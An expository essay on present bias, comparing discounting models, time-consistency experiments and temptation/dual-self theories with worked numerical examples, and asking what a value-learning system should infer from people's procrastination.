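# Present bias and hyperbolic discounting: preference, constraint or error, and what a value learner should infer

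## Procrastination, discounting and the question for a value learner

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now relative to everything that happens later. Economists and psychologists use it to explain why people save less than they meant to, skip the gym they pay for and put off unpleasant work. For example, a person decides on Monday to write a report on Tuesday evening. On Tuesday they watch a film and move the report to Wednesday, and on Wednesday they do the same again. They choose to delay even though they expect to regret it. This fits the psychologist Piers Steel's definition of procrastination, quoted in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task* (Chebolu and Dayan, 2024): "voluntary delay of an intended course of action despite expecting to be worse off".

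An observer can explain these evenings in several ways. The person may want the film more. Or they may want the report more but be unable to resist the film, lose sight of the report, or misjudge how long it will take. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, and particularly to a value learner, a system that infers what a person values from what they do or say in order to act on it.

### Three discounting formulas

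Discounting means giving a reward less weight the longer one has to wait for it. Exponential discounting multiplies the reward by a constant factor δ for each period of delay. Hyperbolic discounting divides it by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k sets the steepness. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives a present reward full weight and multiplies any later reward by both β and δ^t. The further β falls below 1, the stronger the present bias.

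| Form | Weight at delay t | Value lost by waiting from today to tomorrow | Value lost by waiting from day 30 to day 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential (δ = 0.99) | δ^t | 1% | 1% |
| Hyperbolic (k = 1) | 1/(1 + kt) | 50% | 3% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.7, δ = 1) | 1 today, βδ^t afterwards | 30% | 0% |

(Strictly, the formulas apply to pleasures and pains, not to payments. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of the field, stress that someone with enough cash in hand has little reason to care whether a paycheck lands on Friday or Monday. Many experiments use money anyway.)

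If the quasi-hyperbolic person in the last row is offered 10 today or 13 tomorrow, they take the 10, because tomorrow's 13 counts for 13 × 0.7 = 9.1. If the same person is offered 10 in 30 days or 13 in 31 days, both rewards are multiplied by 0.7, so they compare 7 with 9.1 and choose to wait. If their weights are still the same on day 30, the 10 has become immediate and they take it. This switch from the later, larger reward to the earlier, smaller one when it becomes immediate is called a preference reversal.

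An exponential discounter can't do this. They prefer the 13 whenever δ is above 10/13, about 0.77, and delaying both rewards by 30 days multiplies both values by δ^30, so the preference stays the same. Exponential discounting is the only form that never causes plans to reverse by itself. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) trace this result to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

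The report works the same way, except that the immediate effect is unpleasant instead of a small reward. (Ericson and Laibson's example is exercise against a nap.) Suppose writing brings 10 units of unpleasantness that evening and 13 units of relief and credit the next day. Writing tonight is worth −10 + 0.7 × 13 = −0.9, so the person doesn't write. Judged from tonight, writing tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (−10 + 13) = 2.1, so they sincerely plan to write then. But when tomorrow comes, writing that evening is again worth −0.9. A naive person, who doesn't foresee their future present bias, can make the same plan every evening. A sophisticated person foresees it and may look for a commitment, which means giving up some later options or attaching a penalty to them so that they keep to the plan.

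### Reversals on paper and broken plans

The example with 10 and 13 went from two answers given on one day to a conclusion about a choice a month later. That step needs an assumption, which Halevy (2015) made explicit in *Time Consistency* by separating three properties that people often conflate.

- Stationarity: adding the same delay to both options changes nothing. One sitting is enough to test it.
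- Time invariance: the person makes the same choice at every decision date, so long as the delays counted from that date are the same.
- Time consistency: the person ranks two dated rewards the same way whenever someone asks, so plans survive until the time comes to carry them out.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a person is time invariant and time consistent, and prefers 10 today to 13 tomorrow. Time invariance means that on day 30 they will prefer 10 that day to 13 the day after. Time consistency means they already have that preference today, so they now prefer 10 in 30 days to 13 in 31, as stationarity requires. The other two proofs are similar. So a reversal between two questions asked on the same day predicts a broken plan only if the person is also time invariant.

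Halevy tested whether people's choices between earlier and later payments stay the same over time. First-year economics students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 at one date and various amounts, from $99 to $110, a week later. From these choices he worked out how much each student required to wait the extra week. In the first session, the students chose once with the $100 available that day and once with it available in four weeks. Four weeks later they made the second choice again, with the $100 now available immediately, and a coin toss decided whether the old or the new answer counted. This gave three required amounts for each of the 117 students in the main analysis.

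| Pattern | Kept to the earlier choice? | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three answers the same | Yes | 41 |
| Neither stationary nor time invariant, but time consistent | Yes | 15 |
| Stationary but not time invariant | No | 25 |
| Time invariant but not stationary | No | 12 |
| All three answers different | No | 24 |

About 48% of the students were time consistent. Only the 12 students who were time invariant but not stationary fit the pattern that quasi-hyperbolic discounting with fixed weights requires, and just 3 of them leaned towards the present. A test on a single day would have misjudged 40 of the 117 students. Fifteen gave answers that shifted with the delay but later kept to their choice, and 25 gave answers that did not shift with the delay but later changed them. Of the 61 students who changed their minds, 37 moved towards the immediate payment and 24 moved away from it,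 a split that chance could produce.

These counts are slightly too strict, because they treat a one-dollar difference as a change of mind. If differences of one step are ignored, nearly 60% count as time consistent. A second version of the experiment, with 59 students who did not know in advance that they would choose again, had similar results.

Halevy suggests that someone's choices may vary with the calendar because the cash they have on hand varies. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate $100 on offer at one date or the other, and only 4 of them were time invariant, as one would expect if some had run short of money that week. The same behaviour can also arise if a person's discount factor changes at random from one date to the next, as in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026).

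Researchers also disagree about what counts as the same choice on two dates. Schwarz (2017), in *Time consistency and stationarity*, imagines someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. They had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so they want one today. They also know that they will have wine in nine days, so they would rather have none in ten. This violates stationarity, and when day ten comes it will look like a violation of time invariance too, yet the person never disagrees with their future self. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's definitions leave out what happens before and after the choice. Similarly, someone who skips the report on the night of a birthday dinner has not changed their mind about how much it matters.

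### What a value learner infers from the evenings

A value learner cannot directly observe what the report is worth to the person. It can observe only what the person did each evening, and perhaps what they said they planned to do. To infer values from this, it needs a reward function, which describes numerically how good each outcome is for the person, and a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given reward function comes to act. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour by inverting the behavioural model, that is, by finding which reward functions would have led the person to act as they did. Skalse and Abate emphasise that there is often more than one, however much data the learner has.

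The usual behavioural model assumes that a person chooses nearly optimally, with some random slips. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the method's standard assumption and calls it a big limitation, in this case because people may still be learning how to get what they want. A value learner also can't infer the discount rate from behaviour alone. It has to assume a rate or fit one along with everything else, as *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out.

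Suppose the learner knows that the effort of writing the report has a disutility of 10 for the person. If it models them as an exponential discounter with δ close to 1, it must infer from an evening without writing that the finished report is worth less than 10 to them, and treat their repeated plans to write it as noise. If the model includes β = 0.7, it can account for both the delay and the plans. Not writing tonight implies that 0.7 times the report's worth is below 10, so the report is worth less than about 14.3. Planning to write tomorrow implies that it is worth more than 10, so it is worth the effort, though not by a wide margin.

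A learner could also suppose that the person is waiting for an evening when writing comes easily. The economists Bisin and Hyndman note that delay may be the best strategy when effort is harder at some times than at others. If no deadline is near and the person discounts the future only a little, they lose little by waiting, so the report could be worth almost any amount to them.

A learner that predicts behaviour well can still have this problem. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette the person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

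Real records of postponed work are just as open to interpretation. Chebolu and Dayan took data on 173 psychology students who had to spend at least seven hours taking part in experiments during a 16-week semester, and simulated several kinds of student who might have produced such data. One discounts exponentially, by a factor of 0.9 a week, and gets the reward only at the end of term. This student plans from the start to leave the work until late, and does. Another discounts future effort much more steeply than future reward (0.5 a week against 0.9). This student first plans to begin in week 2, in week 2 prefers week 4, and keeps postponing until the end. A third doesn't discount at all and waits for an interesting experiment. All three can end in a late rush, but only the second keeps abandoning a plan. If the third student did discount, the delay would disappear, because a dull experiment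 now would seem better than an interesting one later. Chebolu and Dayan compared the shapes of the curves by eye and did not fit the models to individual students, so the simulations show that each explanation is possible, but not how common it is.

Measuring discounting separately helps only somewhat. Zhang and Ma (2024), who collected the data on that course, also had 84 of the students choose between sooner and later sums of money. *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* reports that students who discounted money more steeply did their hours later on average, with a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between students. The correlation with the day on which they finished was weaker and not statistically significant. In a different experiment, *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* (Le Bouc and Pessiglione, 2022)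 found that procrastination was linked to steep discounting of effort but not significantly to discounting of reward. This pattern held both for choices between now and tomorrow and for how long people took to send back their administrative forms. Discounting is evidently related to procrastination, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained, and it is not settled whether the discounting that matters is of effort or of reward.

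### Ways to read the postponed report

Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused preferences" for the whole family of explanations, because the word "bias" implies that the behaviour is a mistake. "Present bias" is still a useful name for the extra weight on the present, as long as we leave open where that weight comes from.

On the preference reading, present bias is part of what the person wants. Tonight's film matters more to them tonight than finishing the report, so their choice needs no correction. A learner that adopted this reading would stop reminding them about the report and leave the evening free.

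On the constraint reading, the person does as well as limits on foresight, attention or self-control allow, and would choose otherwise without them. Some of these limits are cognitive, meaning that they concern what a person can foresee, keep in mind or work out. The preprint *The Timing of Suboptimality* attributes procrastination to a limit of this kind. In its account, people come close to the mathematically best strategy when they know how much time they have, but fall short of it when they don't, because the planning problem becomes too hard to compute. Behaviour that makes the best use of limited time, attention and computation is called resource-rational. If the limit is cognitive, a learner would take over some of the planning, for instance by dividing the report into steps and bringing up the next one when there is time for it.

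Other limits are motivational. The person knows the report should come first but doesn't have enough self-control to resist the film. More planning would help little here, so the learner would put the film out of reach or offer a deadline with a penalty.

The error reading is that the person miscalculates or misbelieves, and would correct the choice on seeing the mistake. They may think the report takes two hours when it takes ten, so that Thursday always looks early enough. Ericson and Laibson compare a distorted sense of future time to an optical illusion: people who learn of it try to allow for it, and have no obvious reason to tie their own hands. A learner would tell the person how long their last few reports took and let them choose again. (The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, where Chebolu works, matches advice to causes in much this way, with time-bound goals for people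 who underestimate a task and fewer distractions for people who abandon it.)

Alternatively, the person may be responding sensibly to risk. An evening's work is wasted if the client cancels the report or a colleague turns out to have written it already. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that someone who is unsure how likely a reward is to vanish should discount it at a rate that falls with the delay. One standard way of describing that uncertainty gives exactly the hyperbolic formula. This is as-if discounting, behaviour that looks like discounting but comes from something other than caring less about the future. In the models of this kind that Ericson and Laibson survey, the person has no self-control problem and no use for commitment. A learner would find out whether the client still wants the report, pass on the answer, and leave the timing to the person.

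## Present bias as a preference: successive selves that disagree

If present bias is a preference, someone can want the report on Monday and the film on Tuesday without making a mistake on either day. Economists explain this by treating the person at each date as a separate decision-maker, or self, with its own ranking of everything that could happen from then on. The selves share the same tastes and the same β and δ, but they disagree because each gives the extra weight to its own date.

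### From a shifting plan to a game

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who has a fixed stock to consume over several years and discounts each year by its distance from the present. The person picks the best plan and starts to follow it. A year later, they discount the remaining years from that later date, and a different plan is usually best.

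A person will still want to follow the old plan only if the relative weight of any two years stays the same as those years approach. Let λ(t) be the weight on a year t years away. In 1956, the weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is λ(2)/λ(1). In 1957, it is λ(1)/λ(0). If the two ratios are equal, and the same holds for every other pair of neighbouring years, each extra year of delay multiplies the weight by the same constant, which is exponential discounting.

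Strotz thought that people who don't notice the conflict between their present plans and their later preferences may keep revising those plans and become spendthrifts. People who do notice can commit themselves, or they can consider only plans that they will actually follow. He chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant forgoing interest. He found "nothing patently irrational" in such a conflict, so long as the person takes it into account. He thought commitment was not more common because people are unsure what they will want or need later, and so will give something up to keep their options open.

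The β and δ formula came from a model of generations in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968). Each generation gives its own consumption full weight and discounts that of all later generations by an extra factor. It would therefore like the next generation to save more than that generation will choose to. They disagree because each cares more about itself than about its descendants, not because anyone is confused.

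*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied these weights to a single life and called them quasi-hyperbolic. It treats a life of T periods as a game with T players, each of whom controls one period's spending. Laibson's consumers foresee that their later selves will want to spend more than they now plan, so they put their savings into assets that take time to sell. By his count, over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion of domestic assets that US households held in 1994 were illiquid. This is weak evidence of a wish for commitment, because people also buy houses to live in. Unusually, the model implies that easier borrowing can leave people worse off by undoing their commitments.

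Laibson assumed that people foresee their present bias, whereas Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, had assumed that they don't. Two years after Laibson, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, compared people who foresee their bias with people who don't, giving both the same β. They also separated activities whose unpleasant part comes first, such as writing a report, from activities whose reward comes first, such as seeing a film.

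### What each self expects of the next

To predict what a self will do, we need its β and also its belief about the β of later selves, written β̂.

| Person | Actual β | Believed β̂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-consistent | 1 | 1 |
| Sophisticated | below 1 | equal to β |
| Partially naive | below 1 | between β and 1 |
| Naive | below 1 | 1 |

The partially naive person, who knows about the problem but underestimates it, comes from O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*. They define the equilibrium in two steps:

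1. Work out the forecast. Suppose that every later self has the weight β̂, does what is best by its own ranking, and correctly predicts the selves after it.
2. Let the current self choose what is best by its real β, given that forecast.

Each self repeats the second step when its turn comes, and the forecast for any given date must stay the same from one self to the next. This rules out someone who waits on Monday because they expect to act on Tuesday to avoid a long delay, then waits again on Tuesday because they now expect to act on Wednesday.

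A sophisticated person forecasts correctly, so their choices form a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each self's choice is best given how later selves will actually respond. A partially naive person is certain of a wrong β̂ and expects all their later selves to believe it too. This is a simplification, since real people probably have doubts about themselves.

### Four Saturdays

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films get better each week, so the utility lost by missing them is 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it, so it cancels out of every comparison. Let β = 1/2 and δ = 1, values chosen for easy arithmetic. Today's loss then counts in full and any later loss counts half.

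A time-consistent person compares 3 with 5, 8 and 13, and writes on the first Saturday.

A naive person expects their later selves to be time-consistent, and therefore to write on the cheapest Saturday left.

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Later costs, halved | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5, 4, 6.5 | Wait, planning to write on Saturday 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4, 6.5 | Wait, planning to write on Saturday 3 |
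| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | Wait, planning to write on Saturday 4 |
| 4 | 13 | none | Write, because the report is due |

The naive person misses the best film. A sophisticated person works backwards from the last Saturday.

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | If they wait, they will write on | That cost, halved | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 13 | – | – | Write, because the report is due |
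| 3 | 8 | Saturday 4 | 6.5 | Wait |
| 2 | 5 | Saturday 4 | 6.5 | Write |
| 1 | 3 | Saturday 2 | 2.5 | Wait |

So they see the first film and write on the second Saturday. They can wait once because they know that the prospect of missing the best film will make them write the following week.

Partial naivety is not simply halfway between the two. Take someone whose β is 1/2 but who believes it will be 0.7. They predict that on Saturday 3 they would write, since 8 is less than 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, and that on Saturday 2 they would also write, since 5 is less than 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. A completely naive person makes the same predictions, so both end up writing on Saturday 4. This person foresees more than half of their bias, and it doesn't help them at all. If they believed 0.6 instead, they would expect to wait on Saturday 3 (8 against 7.8) and would write on Saturday 2, as the sophisticated person does.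 (In a narrow range between these, for instance at 0.62, they write on Saturday 1. They expect to wait on Saturday 2 and write on Saturday 3, and half of 8 is more than 3.)

### The false belief inside the naive person's choice

The naive and the sophisticated person have the same preferences, but the naive person gives up 13 to do the report and the sophisticated person gives up only 5, because the naive person's forecast is false. So even in the model that treats β as a preference, some of the naive person's delay is an error.

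Suppose that every Saturday someone tells the naive person how their later selves will actually behave.

- On Saturday 1 they learn that, once properly informed, they will write next week. They still wait, because 2.5 is less than 3.
- On Saturday 2 they learn that they won't write on Saturday 3. Waiting now means missing the best film, which counts as 6.5 against 5, so they write.
- On Saturday 3 the news changes nothing. They already knew that waiting meant writing on Saturday 4.

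Only the second decision rests on a mistake. A value learner that treated the whole delay as preference would let the person lose 8 more than they need to, while one that treated it all as error would try to correct the decision on Saturday 1, which involves no mistake.

Some evidence suggests that real people make false forecasts of this kind. Crawford's lecture *Now or Later?* (2014) cites a study of health clubs by DellaVigna and Malmendier. Members paid about $75 a month and went about four times, or $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 each time. Crawford argues that present bias alone can't explain this, because people who correctly predicted their own attendance wouldn't have joined. But a sophisticated person might pay a flat fee so that the next visit costs nothing. That motive is harder to reconcile with another finding, that the members who overpaid most at first also tended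 to take longest to cancel after they stopped going.

### When the reward comes first

Now suppose the person has a coupon for one of the four films, so that 3, 5, 8 and 13 are immediate rewards. The time-consistent person waits for the 13. The naive person also plans to, and passes up the 3 and the 5 because the 13, halved for being in the future, is still worth 6.5. On the third Saturday they use the coupon instead of waiting, since 8 is more than 6.5.

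The sophisticated person foresees this. On Saturday 2, they know that waiting would get them the 8, which counts as 4, so they would take the 5. On Saturday 1, they know that waiting would get them only that 5, which counts as 2.5, so they take the 3. They end up with the worst film because they correctly predicted their own weakness. They would hand the coupon to a friend who could keep it until the last week, since the last film counts as 6.5 on Saturday 1, which is more than 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that the same logic could lead someone who is sure they will eventually become addicted to start now.

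Foresight can also hide present bias. In another of their examples, a paper is worth 12 if the person writes it on Friday night and 18 if they write it on Saturday or Sunday. The sports they would miss are worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. A person without present bias would write on Saturday, for a net value of 10, compared with 9 on Friday and 5 on Sunday. A sophisticated person with β = 1/2 knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, because 18/2 − 8 = 1 is less than (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5. They therefore write on Friday, when doing so is worth 12/2 − 3 = 3 to them and leaving it until Sunday is worth only 2.5. An observer who saw them finish early might easily conclude that they had no present bias.

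In these examples a self can affect its successors only by changing their options. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks this leaves out much of how people control themselves. In his account, people predict what they will do later from what they do today, so today's choice can put a whole series of later rewards at stake. For the person with β = 0.7 who prefers 10 today to 13 tomorrow, waiting loses 0.9 by today's weights. But if they face the same choice next month and expect to choose then as they do now, waiting also gains them 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so they wait. Ainslie argues that hyperbolic discounting explains this kind of self-control better than β and δ do, though β and δ are enough to explain it in this example.

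### How a small bias becomes a large loss

Akerlof once had to send a box of clothes from India to a friend in the United States. For more than eight months he meant to send it the next day. He argued that each decision to wait causes only a small loss, but the losses add up.

For example, suppose a chore takes 100 units of effort and then saves 4 units a day for years. The person has a β of 0.95, so their bias is slight, and a δ close enough to 1 to ignore. If they do the chore today, they count the effort as 100. If they leave it until tomorrow, they also lose a day's savings, but today they count the total as only 0.95 × 104 = 98.8. A naive person therefore waits and loses 4 units. The next day they face the same comparison and wait again. After 30 days they have lost 120 units, more than the effort they were avoiding, and they still plan to do the chore tomorrow.

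A sophisticated person would also rather do it tomorrow than today, but would rather do it today than in two days, because 0.95 × 108 = 102.6. They know how long the delay would last, so they wait one day at most.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this. Suppose no reward or cost can exceed some limit X, and measure losses by weighting all dates equally. When costs are immediate, a sophisticated person can lose at most (1 − β)/β times X, which is about 5% of X when β is 0.95 and approaches zero as β approaches 1. A naive person can lose almost 2X however close β is to 1. When rewards are immediate, the two results swap, because the naive person makes only one bad choice, while the sophisticated person's expectation of giving in later can lead them to give in earlier, and this can repeat back through many periods.

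Slight naivety is enough to make someone put the chore off forever. If their β is 0.95 but they believe it will be 0.97 later, they expect to do the chore tomorrow, because 0.97 × 104 is just over 100. They expect this every day and never do it. If they believed it would be 0.96, they would expect to be willing to wait another day tomorrow too, and they would finish by the second day at the latest. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that for any degree of naivety there is some task that the person will postpone forever.

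They also show that adding a better option can leave a person worse off. Suppose a quick version of the chore takes 20 units of effort and saves 2 a day. If this were the only version, the person would do it at once, because 0.95 × 22 = 20.9 is more than 20. But the full version is worth more in the long run, so they plan to do that tomorrow and end up doing neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this may be why some people who would put their retirement savings into a single available fund never get round to choosing among several. Someone trying to help the person with the chore might do better not to mention the full version.

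### Is β something people want?

The best case for calling present bias a preference is the sophisticated person on Saturday 1. They know what every film is worth and what they will do next week, and they still choose to wait. No further information would change their mind. If a generation can care more about itself than about its grandchildren without making a mistake, it is hard to see why a person on Tuesday can't care more about Tuesday than about Thursday. Strotz took the comparison almost literally: "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals". Crawford points out that economists decided what counts as a bias, and mentions some who think it wrong to deny the rights of present selves.

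The model itself doesn't settle this, because the same equations fit a person who wants to favour the present and a person to whom present costs merely look bigger. Akerlof, as O'Donoghue and Rabin describe him, held the second view and took people's long-run preferences to be their true ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin also judge outcomes mainly from the long-run point of view. (Models of temptation offer a third option, in which the person has one stable ranking but finds it costly to resist.)

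The main difficulty for the preference reading is that no self wants its successors to have the same β. Someone who likes coffee in the morning buys enough for tomorrow, because they are happy for their later self to enjoy it. People do not plan for their own present bias in this way. On Saturday 1, the person would rather write on Saturday 2 than on Saturday 3 (2.5 against 4). Both dates are in the future, so β multiplies both values and doesn't affect the choice. By Saturday 2, they would rather write on Saturday 3 (4 against 5). Each self therefore wants all later selves to act as if β were 1, but exempts itself.

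A defender could reply that some perfectly good preferences work like this. Most parents put their own children first, and don't want other parents to put their own first too. I think this is a good answer to the charge that present-biased preferences are incoherent, but it means a person has a separate ranking for each date, not a single one for a value learner to find.

A learner can sometimes help without taking sides between the selves. The naive person writes the report on Saturday 4, but every Saturday's self ranks writing it on Saturday 2 higher. However, the Saturday 1 self would rather write it on Saturday 2 than on Saturday 1, and the Saturday 2 self would rather it had been written on Saturday 1. A learner choosing between those two dates must decide whose ranking counts.

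## Present bias as a self-control constraint: temptation and willpower

A person could want the report written just as much on Tuesday as on Monday and still watch the film, because resisting it takes effort. In this motivational form of the constraint reading, the person has a single preference ranking that is hard to act on, rather than multiple selves who disagree.

### The price of a tempting option

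Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, turned this idea into a formula. They consider someone who chooses a menu now and picks something from it later, like a person who chooses a restaurant in the morning, before hunger makes the hamburger attractive. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u is the commitment ranking, or how good each option is when it is the only one on the menu, and v is the temptation ranking, or how tempting each option is at the moment of choice. The person picks the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the option they pick. If the menu has only one option, the two v terms cancel and only u remains.

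Suppose again that the report brings 10 units of unpleasantness tonight and 13 units of relief tomorrow, so its u is 3. We set the film's u and the report's v to 0, and vary the film's v.

| Film's v | u + v of report and film | What the person does | Value with the film available | Value with the film removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 and 0 | Writes without effort | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | Writes, at a cost of 2 | 1 | 3 |
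| 5 | 3 and 5 | Watches the film | 0 | 3 |

The person would pay to remove the film whether or not they expect to watch it. When the film's v is 2, they would resist it, and removing it saves them that effort. When v is 5, they would watch it, so removing it gets the report written. They would never pay more than 3, because giving in leaves them only 3 worse off.

Choices between menus therefore show what the person expects to do. If they rank having only the report above having both options, and having both above having only the film, they expect to resist the film. If they are indifferent between having both and having only the film, they expect to give in.

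Gul and Pesendorfer proved that someone's choices between menus fit the formula if and only if they meet four conditions. Three are standard in the theory of choice under risk. The fourth, set betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. This makes sense if unchosen options can only do harm, and if only the most tempting of them matters. Under this condition, temptations can't add up, so a shelf of films can't be harder to resist than the most tempting film on it.

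### The same choices as β, but different welfare

Now suppose that temptation is proportional to tonight's pleasure, so that v is λ times whatever the person feels tonight. Resisting the film then costs 10λ, and the person writes if 3 is more than 10λ. More generally, they maximise

(1 + λ) × tonight + later

Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change which option is best, and gives tonight + later/(1 + λ). This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/(1 + λ) and δ = 1. A β of 0.7 corresponds to a λ of about 0.43, so resisting the film would subtract 4.3 from the value of choosing the report, and the person watches the film. If they can make a binding choice on Monday for Tuesday evening, there is nothing to resist and they choose the report, so their choice reverses even though u stays the same.

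Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, point out that the quasi-hyperbolic and temptation models can predict the same behaviour but disagree about welfare. If λ is 0.2, β is about 0.83 and the person writes in both models. Removing the film is then worth nothing in the quasi-hyperbolic model, because they weren't going to watch it, but worth 2 in the temptation model. The models can also disagree about pensions. If a quasi-hyperbolic saver would have saved as much anyway, a small compulsory contribution that earns no interest only makes them poorer. It can help a tempted saver by putting some of the money out of reach, provided they lose little interest.

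### A planner and a doer

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, reached a similar formula by another route. They built on Thaler and Shefrin's picture, from 1981, of a saver as a farsighted planner and a short-sighted doer. Both parts enjoy the same things in the moment, but only the planner cares about later periods. Each period has two steps:

1. The planner can change what the doer wants, which costs them both some utility.
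2. The doer takes whatever it now likes best.

The planner has to restrain the doer again each period. Because the doer only reacts, the outcome is the same as if one person maximised their discounted utility minus the cost of self-control. In the simplest version, this cost is λ times the immediate utility that the person gives up.

Suppose a person can have 10 today or 13 tomorrow. Waiting gives up 10 today, so it is worth 13 − 10λ, and the person takes the 10 if λ is above 0.3, or equivalently if β is below 10/13. If they choose a month ahead, the doer gives up nothing today, so the planner can choose the 13 with no self-control penalty.

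Fudenberg and Levine's model no longer matches β when later choices also need willpower. They applied it to the four Saturdays, on which writing the report means missing films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. With λ = 1, which corresponds to β = 1/2, a person who writes on one of the first three Saturdays loses 6, 10 or 16 in utility, because they miss the film and also have to resist it. On the last Saturday they lose only 13, because the report is due and they have no tempting alternative to resist. The person therefore writes on the first Saturday, whereas the sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic person writes on the second and the naive person on the last. The planner doesn't give next week's effort half weight, because they know it will take willpower too.

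This makes it hard to explain the postponed report by self-control costs alone. If every evening is the same, the person in this model writes at once or never, rather than sincerely planning each night to write tomorrow. Fudenberg and Levine reply that real evenings differ. When the value of leisure varies, for example with the weather, the person waits for an evening when they would miss little, and waits longer if self-control costs are higher. But this person knows how long they are likely to wait, so explaining a plan that keeps failing still requires a false forecast, perhaps of their own willpower.

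The original model's predictions also depend too much on how one divides time into periods. In *Timing and Self-Control* (2012), Fudenberg and Levine showed that adding periods in which nothing happens can change them, and that the problem goes away if the doer looks slightly ahead.

### Measuring the cost of resisting

In 2002 Gul and Pesendorfer knew of no experimental evidence about self-control in their sense. In *Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans*, Raio and Glimcher (2021) tried to put a price on self-control. They gave hungry dieters $10 and asked how much of it they would pay to have a tempting food replaced by a less tempting one for half an hour. The dieters bid before the food arrived and again every few minutes while it sat in front of them. Each bid had a 2% chance of counting, in an auction that rewarded people for bidding what the replacement was worth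 to them.

| Group | Dieters | Average bid | Share who ate the food |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic version | 32 | $1.57 | 22% |
| Lost a $15 bonus if they ate it | 34 | $2.85 | 0% |
| Held a forearm in ice water beforehand | 31 | $3.38 | 23% |

The dieters were evidently willing to pay to avoid temptation, and more so under stress, though their bids varied widely. But a bid doesn't measure only the effort of resisting, because someone who expects to give in is paying to avoid the outcome instead, as in the film example. Nobody in the bonus group ate the food, so their bids probably come closest to measuring that effort, but some of that $2.85 may have been to avoid the risk of losing the $15.

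Raio and Glimcher found no sign that bids rose on average as the half hour went on, but resisting temptation may still reduce performance afterwards. In *Temptation at Work*, Bucciol, Houser and Piovesan (2013) asked people not to join others in watching a funny video for ten minutes. These people were less productive on the next task, so someone who resists the film might write a worse report. Brain imaging also provides some indirect evidence. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2013) combined imaging studies and found an anatomical link between self-control and the registering of mental effort.

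The cost may also depend on what else the person is doing. Fudenberg and Levine discuss an experiment in which Shiv and Fedorikhin asked people to remember a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the real desserts were on the table, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. With photographs the figures were 45% and 42%. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that remembering the digits used up resources that self-control needs, and that each further bit of restraint costs more than the last. (The digits may also simply have kept people from thinking about their health.)

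If costs do rise in this way, adding an option can change the choice between the others, which Gul and Pesendorfer's formula doesn't allow. Someone who picks broccoli over frozen yogurt may switch to the yogurt when the menu also includes ice cream, because holding out for the broccoli has become too hard.

### Ainslie's alternative: today's choice as a precedent

In *Procrastination* (2008), Ainslie argues that people discount everything hyperbolically by delay, and that putting off dull work shows this more clearly than drinking or gambling does. He thinks cravings are the wrong place to start, though temptation models often bring them to mind. People who are cleaning a room put off the grubbiest part, and Ainslie himself adds columns of figures by starting with those that look likely to give round numbers. If strong emotion explained impulses, it would have to explain these choices too,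 and then "strong emotion" would mean only that one option is slightly more attractive than another.

The animal experiments he cites support parts of this. Pigeons would accept more than three times as much pecking if they could start it a few seconds later, but that experiment didn't test whether their preference reversed. Rats' preferences did reverse, though in an experiment that used shocks rather than a dull task. They rarely chose a brief immediate shock to avoid a much longer one a few seconds later, but chose it at least half the time when both shocks were further off.

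More recent evidence from people also suggests that a strong pull makes self-control harder. Participants in *The role of anticipated emotions in self-control* (2024) had an average of 63 conflicts over putting up with something unpleasant and 50 over resisting a temptation. They felt the conflicts over unpleasant things less strongly and succeeded in 67% of them, compared with 44% of the conflicts over temptations.

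Ainslie's argument counts against craving as a general explanation, but not against the temptation formula. A film with a v of 3.1 beats the report even if nobody craves it. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, too, any immediate advantage tempts the doer.

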